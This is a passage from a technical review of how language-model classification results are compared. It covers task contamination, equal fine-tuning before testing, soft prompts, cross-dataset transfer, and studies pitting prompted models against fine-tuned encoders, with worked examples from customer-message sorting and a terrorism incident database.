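This result is weaker than it appears. The five combinations they excluded all involved the three newest GPT-3-series models, and a capable model might write a plausible example of a task it was never trained on. Models without instruction tuning can't follow the request, so they are counted as clean whatever their training data contained. The remaining 51 combinations therefore mostly involve weak models that might have failed anyway.

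The direct evidence is mixed too. The data used to turn LLaMA into Alpaca contained eight examples of film-review sentiment, the task SST-2 tests, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on SST-2. But Alpaca also gained 24.2 points on CREPE, and Li and Flanigan found no examples of that task in the data.

The models that failed to beat the majority baseline, whatever the cause, date from 2023 or earlier. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested small open models on diagnosing hospital patients from their records. One model that answered "appendicitis" for nearly every patient scored 25.0%. MedGemma-3-4B, which Google had adapted to medicine, scored 69.4% with no practice on the benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored well above the majority baseline on Gupta's help-desk tickets. These results show that later models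 can score well above a constant answer on specialised classification tasks. They don't prove that the newer models lacked task exposure. MedGemma clearly had some relevant training, and the help-desk tickets may have resembled something in Haiku's training data.

### Equal practice for 56 models

Comparing datasets by date can't separate the effect of practice from everything else that changed between models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model the same practice and looked at how much the models still differed.

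1. They took 56 base models, meaning models without a separate instruction-tuning stage, with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They divided them at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention practices such as instruction data in pretraining.
2. They estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × weights × training tokens. By this formula, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B used about the same amount, because the smaller model trained on 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion.
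3. They scored all the models on MMLU and GSM8K, and estimated the gap between newer and older models at equal compute.
4. They fine-tuned every model on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.
5. They scored the models and estimated the gap again.

The estimate comes from fitting

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

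where *A* is accuracy, *C* is compute and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. Below the threshold $c_e$, extra compute doesn't lift a model above guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

Before the fine-tuning, newer models outscored older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Afterwards, both gaps were about half a point and not statistically significant, because the older models had gained much more than the newer ones. Some older models rose from chance accuracy to well above it.

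So much fine-tuning doesn't seem to have hidden real differences between models, because the fine-tuned scores still rose steadily with compute, and more regularly than before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning settings don't seem to have favored older models either. When the researchers gave the newer models the best of five learning rates on MMLU and left the older ones on their original settings, the gap stayed at half a point.

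The training data seems to matter more than the date. When the researchers divided the same models by language, those trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Giving all the models equal practice removed these leads too.

The finding is that newer models' lead at equal compute came mostly from practice. Newer models can still be better, since many used more training compute, and Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the weights, which makes it much cheaper to run.

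### Recreating the gap on purpose

If practice caused the gap, giving practice to only some models should also produce a gap. The researchers used older models as a control group and fine-tuned copies of them on the same task data to make a treatment group. They then fine-tuned both groups to see whether equal practice would remove the treatment group's advantage. The table shows each gap in points and includes a repeat of the main experiment on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

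| Comparison | MMLU, before | MMLU, after equal practice | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older chat models | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |

The artificial gaps were close in size to the real ones. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only their compute and their score. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 73.9%, but fell to 52.5%, barely better than chance, once the older models were trained on 64,000 practice examples.

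### The same questions in another format

Leaked test questions could also explain a lead on MMLU, so the researchers looked at two benchmarks where newer models had no lead, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). Testers normally score both by comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers, without showing the model any options. The researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's style, with the options listed and a letter as the answer.

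| Benchmark | Gap with answer probabilities | Gap with lettered options | Lettered options, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions and answers were the same, so memorised answers probably don't explain a gap that appears only with letters. The newer models were better at answering lettered questions. The reverse experiment supports this explanation, since the newer models' lead fell to 0.8 points when the researchers scored MMLU by answer probabilities.

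The company's text classification prompt lists five classes as options A to E and requires a one-letter answer, so it is a multiple-choice question. A model with a lot of practice in that format could score higher than another model that is equally good at interpreting the messages. With an open model, the analyst can check for this by also classifying each message by the probabilities the model assigns to the class names.

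Equal practice had mixed results on harder benchmarks. It reduced gaps of about 1.5 points to almost nothing on GPQA and MuSR, which the designers of a public leaderboard had chosen partly because they thought models had not seen them. On MMLU Pro it only reduced the gap from 3.6 points to 2.4. The practice has to resemble the test, apparently even in the number of options. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. After the researchers deleted six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, practice cut the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

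### Train-before-test

Train-before-test means giving every compared model the same task-specific training before scoring it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether this makes different benchmarks rank models more similarly. They used 61 models with up to 14 billion weights and 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. They trained every model on every benchmark for five passes at each of three learning rates and used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

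They then compared the rankings from each pair of benchmarks. Kendall's tau averaged 0.52 when they tested the models as released and 0.76 after training, which means two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before training and 88% after. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so without equal practice even two tests of the same subject ordered almost a quarter of the model pairs differently.

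Agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that a ranking is right. A ranking by number of weights would be the same on every benchmark, and these models range from 70 million to 14 billion weights, so size could explain much of the agreement. Zhang and colleagues have evidence that the rankings after fine-tuning reflect something the models already had. Ranking base models by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning gave similar results, with an average tau of 0.78. But larger models are usually better at predicting text too. The rankings are probably more useful for choosing between a small and a large model than between two models of similar size.

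The researchers left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models not improving. Leaving them out makes sense if the purpose is to equalise practice, but it may also have raised the average agreement.

### Soft prompts

Full fine-tuning may teach a model new facts and skills as well as the format. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) propose a much smaller adjustment in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*. They freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, which is a short series of vectors placed before the input, where the vectors for a written instruction would normally go. Ten of these vectors contain roughly 40,000 numbers, about 0.0006% as many as a model with 7 billion weights.

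In a blog post of the same title, Erkan gives an example from GSM8K. A base model correctly works out that a girl has 16 seashells, but then repeats the question and answers it with 8. The scoring program checks for "#### 16" and marks the model wrong. With a soft prompt, the model writes the answer in the right form and stops.

Erkan and colleagues measured knowledge and format separately on seven models and seven datasets. After 80 training steps, which take about a minute and a half on a 7-billion-parameter model, 90 to 100% of answers were in the right format. The share with the right content, regardless of format, stayed flat. Base models' scores with soft prompts also predicted their ranking after full instruction tuning better than their scores with ordinary prompts did. But ordinary prompts were a weak baseline, because many base models scored near zero with them and the resulting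 rankings were mostly noise.

A soft prompt corrects for less than full fine-tuning does. A model that has practised the substance of a task, such as telling a fault from a return, keeps that advantage. For a task with fixed classes, the soft prompt may be unnecessary, because scoring the candidate labels by their probabilities already avoids most format errors, as Erkan acknowledges. Training the soft prompt also uses about 640 labelled examples, which belong in the label budget.

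### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Many tests have no training set to practise on. For these tests, Wang and Heckel use reinforcement learning instead, in which a program rewards some of a model's answers and changes the weights to make similar answers more likely. Their method has two stages.

1. The model practises on one labelled example. The program rewards correct answers, which teaches the model the format.
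2. The model practises on the test questions without their labels. It answers each question 32 times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it.

If 25 of 32 attempts sorted "I was charged twice in March" under "billing", the program would reward those 25. The second stage can fail badly without the first. In the hospital test, a model that skipped the labelled example ended up answering "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because unanimous answers always earn the reward.

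Wang and Heckel tested whether training on test questions without their answers is a form of contamination. They trained models on half of MATH500, a set of competition problems, and tested them on both halves. Accuracy was nearly the same on each half, so the gains don't depend on having seen the particular questions.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions' published scores averaged 27 points higher than the base model's. After all the models had the same practice, the difference almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. A Llama model with 3 billion weights showed a similar pattern on MATH500. Before practice, the base version scored 0.6% and a fine-tuned version scored 50.0%. After practice, they scored 40.5% and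 46.3%.

Wang and Heckel took the scores before practice from the original papers but measured the scores after practice themselves, so differences in prompts and scoring may account for part of the change. The practice may also have taught the base models some mathematics, in which case unfamiliarity with the task doesn't explain all of the original gap. Still, a model that can't do mathematics is unlikely to go from 0.6% to 40.5% with the help of one labelled example.

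DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, kept a consistent lead after every model was given the same practice on the task. So fine-tuning can add ability that brief practice doesn't reproduce.

### Objections to equal practice

All these methods need access to the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues blame providers who don't allow fine-tuning. They may be right, but a company still can't use these methods to compare closed models that it can't fine-tune.

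The result can also depend on the practice data. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a small version of Qwen2.5-Math on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. A tester could therefore change the outcome of a close comparison by picking a different dataset. Wang and Heckel's own method uses a single labelled example, and changing that example moved accuracy by less than 1 point. But the method rewards agreement between answers, so it doesn't suit tasks such as programming, where correct answers can look different. Zhang and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using each benchmark's own training set, which many newer benchmarks lack.

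Computing time matters less for one company than for a leaderboard. On GSM8K, Wang and Heckel took 19 minutes to test a 0.6-billion-parameter model as released. Fine-tuning the model and then testing it took 32 times as long, and their own method took 6.6 times as long.

The most important objection is that equal practice measures a model's potential rather than its performance as delivered. Suppose the company tries two open models. With a prompt, model A scores 84% and model B 78%. After training on the same 2,000 messages, A scores 87% and B 89%. The company should choose A if it intends to prompt and B if it intends to fine-tune. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection and recommend reporting both kinds of score.

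### A zero-shot model against a trained one

A zero-shot model and a fine-tuned encoder have usually both had training relevant to the task. The encoder learned from the company's own messages, which count toward the label budget. The prompted model is called "zero-shot" because the company gave it no examples, but its developers may have trained it on far more messages of a similar kind, which the company can't count and the developers may not disclose.

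If the prompted model wins on the company's own recent messages, the company can reasonably use it without training anything. The result doesn't show that sorting messages requires no training, or that the model would do as well on a task its developers never practised. Many online shops use the five classes here. If the company later adds a class that exists only in its own procedures, such as messages eligible for a goodwill refund, earlier practice will help less. The analyst should score such a class separately before relying on the prompted model for it.

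If training an open model on 2,000 messages raises its accuracy by only 1 point, the model may already have had similar practice, so the small gain doesn't show that training is unhelpful for this task. The newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study also gained little from fine-tuning, probably because they had already had most of the practice it provided.

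## Results on datasets a model was not trained on

So far the company's analyst has trained and tested the encoder on messages from the same inbox. Many published comparisons instead test models on a dataset from a different source and report how well they handle "unseen" data. These results matter to anyone whose future data will differ from the labelled data they have. People also cite them as evidence for a different claim, that prompting beats fine-tuning in general.

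### Senses of "unseen"

A test can be new to a model in several ways. The examples below are for an encoder trained on the company's messages.

| What is new | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Next week's messages from the same inbox | Customers, classes and labelling rules |
| Dataset | Another shop's messages, sorted into the same five classes by that shop's staff | The task, at least in name |
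| Domain or language | Messages to an insurer, or messages in Spanish | Most of the classes |
| Labels | A sixth class for goodwill refunds | The messages |
| Kind of task | Judging whether a reply answers the customer's question | Very little |

Cross-dataset transfer is a model's performance on a dataset other than the one it was trained on, usually for the same task. Unlike an ordinary test set, which only has new items, a different dataset often changes several things at once. For example, another shop's customers write about other products, and its staff may apply the class names differently.

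"Unseen" can also refer to different stages of training. *BTZSC*, which tests models on 22 English classification datasets, counts a model as zero-shot if nobody used labelled examples from those tasks to train or select it. The datasets are public, so some of the models' pretraining data may include them, as the paper acknowledges.

### Held-out tasks in FLAN and T0

Two research teams tested models on new kinds of task by leaving all datasets of those kinds out of instruction tuning. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) presented FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion weights, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). To test FLAN on inference, they trained a version without any inference datasets. They also left out the paraphrase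 datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is too similar to inference.

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For that count, Wei and colleagues chose the instruction with the best validation score on each dataset, which required labels from the "unseen" datasets.

Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, avoided this problem with T0, a model with 11 billion weights. They reported its median score over all the prompts for each dataset. They held four kinds of task out of training: inference, sentence completion, distinguishing the senses of a word, and working out what a pronoun refers to. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets, with about a sixteenth of the weights.

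These tasks were less new to the models than the term "held-out" suggests. Webson and colleagues call the boundaries between tasks "fuzzy", and deciding where to draw them takes judgement. They kept paraphrase datasets in T0's training, so by FLAN's stricter rule T0 had been trained on something close to inference. FLAN's classification prompts listed the possible answers, so the model could learn to choose from a list on one task and do the same on another. Pretraining may also have included examples of the tasks. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which are in effect labelled examples of question answering. Both groups checked for overlap between their test data and the pretraining text and found no sign that it mattered much, but such checks don't detect different examples of the same kind of task.

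T0's improvement over its starting point is stronger evidence for multitask training than its lead over GPT-3. Without that training, the same model did much worse on all the held-out datasets. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the improvement came from training on other tasks. However, instruction tuning lowered FLAN's scores on held-out tasks for versions with 8 billion weights or fewer, while T0 improved even at 3 billion. Webson and colleagues suggest that a different pretraining objective and more varied prompts could explain the difference.

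Even with this improvement, T0 was still well behind models fine-tuned on the test task itself.

### Two companies and two questions

Suppose company B, another online shop, sorts its messages into the same five classes as the company in the running example, now called company A. Each company trains an encoder on its own messages. They then test both encoders and one prompted model on messages from both companies.

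| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on A | 83% | 71% |
| Encoder trained on B | 68% | 88% |
| Prompted model | 84% | 79% |

A company can find out whether training is worthwhile by comparing the prompted model with a small encoder trained on its own messages. For company A, the prompted model scores 84% and the encoder 83%, so training gains nothing. For company B, the prompted model scores 79% and the encoder 88%, so training gains nine percentage points.

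If company B had no labelled messages to train on, it should use the prompted model, which scores 79%, rather than company A's encoder, which scores 71%.

A paper that reported only the 79% and the 71% might conclude that prompting works better than fine-tuning. That would be good advice for a company with no labels, but company B couldn't use it to decide whether to label some messages and train, because the comparison leaves out the encoder that scores 88%. Any test of a zero-shot model against a classifier trained elsewhere has this limitation, even if the lead is large and the researchers tuned both sides carefully.

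The opposite mistake is to show company B's 88% to a shop that has no labels and no plans to collect any.

### The same class names with different rules

Some of the fall from 83% to 71% may come from differences in how the two companies label messages, rather than from how well company A's encoder handles the language of company B's customers. Suppose 120 of company B's 1,000 test messages resemble "The kettle leaks, can I send it back?" Company A files these under returns and company B under technical faults. Company A's encoder classifies all 120 as returns, so all 120 count as errors under company B's labels.

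The encoder classifies 710 of the other 880 messages correctly. By company A's rule, it would get 830 of the 1,000 right, or 83%. This equals its score on company A's inbox, so a single difference in labelling rules accounts for the whole fall.

Company B can check for this by looking at which classes the encoder confuses. If most of the errors are faults labelled as returns, and a person reading them finds that the encoder's answers follow a consistent rule, the definitions are the likely cause. Errors scattered over all the classes suggest instead that the encoder generalizes poorly to the new messages.

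A prompted model has a practical advantage here because company B can state its rule in one sentence of the prompt, while company A's encoder would need new labelled examples to learn it. But if only the prompted model received the rule, part of its eight-point lead comes from the rule.

### Hate-speech models with one dataset left out

In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) report real results for all three kinds of system in the invented table. They combined 36 English datasets on hate speech and related problems, with about 650,000 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They then trained nine more versions, each with one of the nine test datasets left out. The nine datasets contain 17 tasks, mostly classification.

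| Qwen3-4B | Mean score over 17 tasks |
|---|---|
| Prompted, zero-shot | 50.4 |
| Trained on the other datasets | 56.4 |
| Trained on all datasets, including the one tested | 70.3 |

Training on other hate-speech datasets raised the score by 6 points, and adding the target dataset's own training examples raised it by another 14. A moderator with no labels for a new platform could expect existing datasets to help somewhat, but much less than labelling the platform's own posts would.

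Even the 6 points may overstate the benefit of training, because the fine-tuned models had been trained on the same prompt formats that the test used, while Edman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise the zero-shot prompts. They also prompted GPT-5 mini, a commercial model that newer ones have since surpassed. It averaged 55.3 and beat the versions trained on other datasets on 9 of the 17 tasks. For someone without labels, prompting that model worked about as well as fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model on hundreds of thousands of related examples.

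On six tasks, training on the other datasets lowered the score below the zero-shot score. Three of the six ask whether an offensive or hateful post is aimed at a particular target. In the training data for these three, 51%, 85% and 88% of posts are labelled "targeted". Edman and colleagues suggest that the annotators followed different guidelines or that the researchers collected the posts differently.

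That can't be the whole explanation, because on the two lopsided datasets the zero-shot model also beat a model trained only on the dataset's own examples, by 63.4 to 52.3 and by 72.8 to 62.3. On the dataset where 85% of test posts are targeted, always answering "targeted" would give a macro-F1 of about 46, and the version trained on other datasets scored 44.0. Training may have taught the models to favour the common class, which macro-F1 penalises. The conclusion might have been different if the models had been compared on accuracy.

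### Other ways to classify without labels

A company with no labelled messages has options besides prompting a chatbot or borrowing another company's encoder. *BTZSC* compares 38 models of several kinds, none of them knowingly trained on its datasets. An inference model, for example, can score whether a statement such as "This message is about billing" follows from the customer's message. The program tests one such statement for each class and picks the class with the highest score. An embedding model compares the vector for the message with the vector for each class description. Rerankers, which developers build to order search results, score each class description as if it were a document that might match the message.

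The table shows the model of each kind with the highest mean macro-F1 over all 22 datasets. The last column gives that model's mean on the three intent datasets, which most resemble a customer inbox because they include banking questions and requests to an assistant.

| Kind of model | Best model | All datasets | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Prompted model | Mistral Nemo, 12B | 0.67 | 0.46 |
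| Embedding model | GTE-large | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Inference model | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Encoder with no such training | BERT-large | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Qwen3-8B, a prompted model of the same family and size as the reranker, scored 0.66 overall and 0.48 on intent, so the reranker's lead isn't due to size. The reranker's training on one kind of matching task transferred well to labels outside its training data.

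The largest prompted model had 12 billion weights, because the benchmark covers models that can run quickly. It also used a simple prompt template. The leading commercial models would probably score higher, so the table is poor evidence that rerankers beat prompting in general. It better supports including a reranker or an embedding model in a fair comparison for a company with no labels. Since *BTZSC* includes no model trained on the test datasets, it can't show how much the company would gain by labelling its messages.

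### Judges trained on one scoring scheme

Training on related data can also make a model worse at a task it already does well. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) studied judges, which are models that grade another model's answers from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, on English, Spanish and Basque versions of about 100,000 answers graded by a GPT model. They tested the judges on RECON, which was made by a similar automatic procedure, and on FLASK, where people had graded the answers.

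The table shows the correlation between the judges' grades and the correct ones in English, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

| Latxa | RECON, zero-shot | RECON, trained | FLASK, zero-shot | FLASK, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 0.526 | 0.841 | 0.301 | 0.393 |
| 70 billion weights | 0.803 | 0.900 | 0.594 | 0.440 |

The small judge improved on both test sets. The large judge improved on RECON but got worse on FLASK, and the same happened in Spanish and Basque. Another table in the paper lists the large judge's zero-shot correlation on FLASK as 0.524, which makes the drop smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Without labels from human graders, the best of these four options for FLASK was the large judge with no training.

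The large judge gave more answers a 5 after each pass through the training data. Zubiaga and colleagues suspect that training made it overconfident. The judge may also have learned how a GPT model awards grades, which would help it on RECON but make it agree less with human graders. If so, the fall on FLASK is partly due to a difference in labelling rules.

Switching to a new language hurt performance less than switching to a new scoring scheme. Averaged over several 8-billion-parameter models, training on English alone gave a correlation of 0.636 on the Basque version of RECON, compared with 0.567 for no training and 0.724 for training on Basque. The Basque test was a translation of the English one, so the grading rules stayed the same. Language can matter more when the task depends on particular words. Edman and colleagues found that full training on English hate speech lowered classification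 scores in other languages below zero-shot scores, and that results were especially poor on slurs.

### A router that learned the wrong thing

A router decides whether to give a question to a cheap model or an expensive one, based on whether the cheap model can handle it. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) compared two ways of predicting whether a small model would answer correctly. The first was a logistic regression on question embeddings, trained on 1,000 labelled examples from MMLU-Pro. The second needed no labels and used the average log-probability that the small model assigned to the tokens of its own answer, on the theory that a model gives lower probabilities when it is guessing.

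Nguyen measured both by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher score than one it got wrong. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. The figures are averages over three small models.

| Method | New MMLU-Pro questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained router | 0.662 | 0.546 |
| Answer log-probability | 0.681 | 0.782 |

The router did almost as well as the log-probabilities on new questions from MMLU-Pro, the dataset it was trained on, but it fell close to chance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Nguyen explains that the router had learned which regions of the embedding space held easy MMLU-Pro questions, and TriviaQA's questions lie elsewhere. This is plausible, since a router trained on one small model's successes also worked for the other two models on MMLU-Pro.

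One pair of datasets is too little evidence for Nguyen's claim that this weakness is structural. The router was a simplified version of a published system. The datasets also differ in format, since TriviaQA asks for short written answers and MMLU-Pro for a choice among ten. Most importantly, nobody trained a router on TriviaQA, so the experiment doesn't show whether labelling 1,000 TriviaQA questions would have been worthwhile. It does give a good reason not to reuse a router on different questions.

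### Fine-tuning and in-context learning at equal size

Earlier studies concluded that in-context learning generalises better than fine-tuning, but some of them compared very large prompted models, such as GPT-3, with fine-tuned encoders hundreds of times smaller. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) removed this difference by testing both methods on the same seven OPT models, which had 125 million to 30 billion weights. OPT is a family of open next-token models that all had the same pretraining data.

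Each method used 16 labelled examples. The researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights for 40 passes over the examples, training it to answer "Yes" or "No". They repeated both methods with ten different sets of examples.

The examples came from MNLI or RTE, and the test questions came from HANS, an inference dataset designed to defeat a common shortcut. A model can do quite well on ordinary inference questions by answering "yes" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. That shortcut gives the wrong answer on a pair such as "The shop charged the customer" and "The customer charged the shop".

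The table shows the fine-tuned model's average accuracy on HANS minus the prompted model's, in percentage points. The researchers chose each fine-tuned checkpoint by its score on the original dataset.

| Models compared | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1.3B | +2 | +1 |
| Both 2.7B | +3 | +1 |
| Both 6.7B | +12 | +9 |
| Both 13B | +11 | +8 |
| Both 30B | −2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned 350M, prompted 30B | −9 | −7 |

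At equal size, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting or better, although comparing only the models in the last row would suggest that prompting generalises better. A fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion weights did slightly better than the prompted one with 30 billion. In a repeat with Pythia, another open model family, and examples from RTE, fine-tuning matched prompting at one of five sizes and scored 2 to 8 points higher at the other four.

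The researchers ran the same comparison on paraphrases, but it was uninformative because only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat the majority-class baseline even on the original dataset.

Mosbach and colleagues also found that the largest fine-tuned models kept improving on HANS as the number of training examples increased to 128. In-context learning couldn't use as many, because 32 examples from RTE exceeded OPT's limit of 2,048 tokens. Current models accept far longer prompts, so this advantage of fine-tuning has probably shrunk.

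OPT and Pythia also had no instruction tuning, and current models are much better at using a prompt. Both methods' results varied widely between samples of 16 examples. The study is therefore weak evidence about which method would do better today. Its conclusion about the older comparisons still holds, because comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned model hundreds of times smaller can't show how fine-tuning itself affects generalisation.

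### Choosing a checkpoint with the new data

A fine-tuned model's score on new data can swing widely during training while its score on the original data barely moves, so the result depends heavily on which checkpoint is tested. When Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on the original dataset, only the largest models did well on HANS, but smaller ones also did well when the checkpoints were chosen by accuracy on HANS itself. With checkpoints chosen by HANS accuracy, 7 of 10 runs of a model with 2.7 billion weights, fine-tuned on examples from RTE, were at least as accurate on HANS as on RTE.

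Choosing checkpoints with HANS labels increases the number of labels used, and it inflates the score if the same items are also used for testing. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning beats in-context learning at 30 billion weights. The table above shows fine-tuning tying or losing slightly at that size, so their conclusion seems to depend on checkpoints chosen with HANS labels.

Few labels are needed, though. For a model with 13 billion weights, accuracy on 50 random HANS examples had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full set during training. Fifty examples were enough to tell the good checkpoints from the bad ones because their accuracies differed by a lot, but they wouldn't be enough to separate two checkpoints a few points apart.

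Company B could do the same with company A's encoder. It would label 50 of its messages, ask company A for several checkpoints, keep the one that does best on those 50 and measure its accuracy on other messages. If company B can label a few hundred messages, it should also try training the encoder on them.

### Several new test sets

Success on one new dataset doesn't reliably predict success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and the newer OLMo 2 models on small samples of an inference dataset and tested each on seven other datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the largest models after training on 128 examples from SNLI, averaged over three runs. Random guessing gives 50%.

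| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, new items | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail, science questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| PAWS, paraphrases with reordered words | 49.7 | 69.6 |

A study that tested only on SciTail would find that OPT generalises much better than OLMo 2, but testing only on PAWS would lead to the opposite conclusion. The checkpoints used were those that scored best on SNLI, and OPT's low score on HANS fits the finding that such checkpoints can do badly on HANS.

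Test sets might still agree about which checkpoints of a single model generalise well. To find out, Boglioni and colleagues had to allow for the fact that a checkpoint that does better on the original dataset usually does better everywhere. They predicted the score on each new test set from the score on the original one, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores:

$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{\text{orig}}), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

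Here $s_t^d$ is the score of checkpoint *t* on test set *d*, and $f^d$ is the prediction. Suppose a checkpoint's accuracy on SNLI predicts 70% on RTE and 60% on HANS, but the checkpoint scores 73% and 56%. The differences are +3 and −4 points. If RTE and HANS measured the same general skill, checkpoints that scored above the prediction on one would tend to do so on the other, and the correlation ρ would be positive.

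The researchers found no consistent pattern in the correlations between test sets. Results on the same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. Larger models didn't have stronger correlations, and changing the training dataset made no systematic difference.

The experiment covers only inference, and each result comes from three training runs. It also compares checkpoints of one model, so it doesn't rule out that a generally better model will do better on most new datasets. But it is a good reason to test on several new datasets before calling a model robust. If company A wants to sell its encoder to other shops, it should test the encoder on labelled messages from several shops, not just company B, and report each score separately, because a good average could hide a shop where the encoder does no better than guessing.

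## Recent head-to-head studies checked against the conditions

Researchers have compared prompted and fine-tuned models for years without settling which is better. Bucher and Martini (2024) described the earlier comparisons as conflicting, and their own paper is titled *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models in Text Classification*. Of the seven newer comparisons examined here, six of them from 2026, fine-tuned models won five and prompted models won two. When a fine-tuned model wins, a poor prompt is a concern, but leaked test items and earlier exposure to the task seldom are.

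### Attack types in a terrorism database

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) tested models on sorting terrorist incidents into nine types, such as bombing, kidnapping and assassination. The descriptions came from the Global Terrorism Database, whose researchers had already labelled each incident. Three models were trained on 170,623 incidents from before 2017: ConfliBERT, an encoder pretrained on texts about political conflict; ModernBERT, a general encoder from 2024; and a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The prompted models, which included three commercial ones from late 2025, all got a single prompt that listed the names of the nine types, with no definitions or demonstrations.

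The table gives results on 2,000 incidents from 2017 or later. An incident can have several types, and accuracy is the share of incidents for which the model gets all of them right.

| Model | Use | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | Fine-tuned | 79.7% | 0.708 |
| ModernBERT | Fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.580 |
| Llama 8B | Fine-tuned | 72.9% | 0.610 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted | 65.9% | 0.602 |
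| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prompted | 61.0% | 0.526 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prompted | 56.5% | 0.492 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher than ModernBERT on macro-F1, so Meher's statement that no prompted model matched any fine-tuned one holds for accuracy but not for macro-F1. The difference is too small to mean much, because macro-F1 gives a ninth of the weight to hijackings, and a sample of this size would contain only about eight of them. Still, 170,623 training examples didn't give ModernBERT, a general encoder, a clear lead on the rare classes.

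The weak point of the comparison is the prompt, which doesn't explain how the database separates an assassination from an armed assault. Meher expects that better prompts would help, but argues that writing them could take as much work as fine-tuning. Copying the database's codebook into the prompt takes only minutes, though, and Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, tried this with newer models on all 37,709 test incidents. With class names alone, Jev scored 71.5%, OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna 70.9% and the open Qwen3.8-27B 68.0%. ConfliBERT, which Meher measured at 79.3% on the same incidents, was more accurate than the newer models whether or not their prompts included the codebook. The gap may be slightly larger than these scores show, because Denney and DiGiuseppe checked only the first attack type listed for each incident, an easier standard than Meher's.

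So Meher's conclusion holds for this task, and testing on later years than the training data is more realistic than using a random split. The conclusion applies to people with a very large labelled archive, but Denney and DiGiuseppe point out that researchers starting a new task rarely have one.

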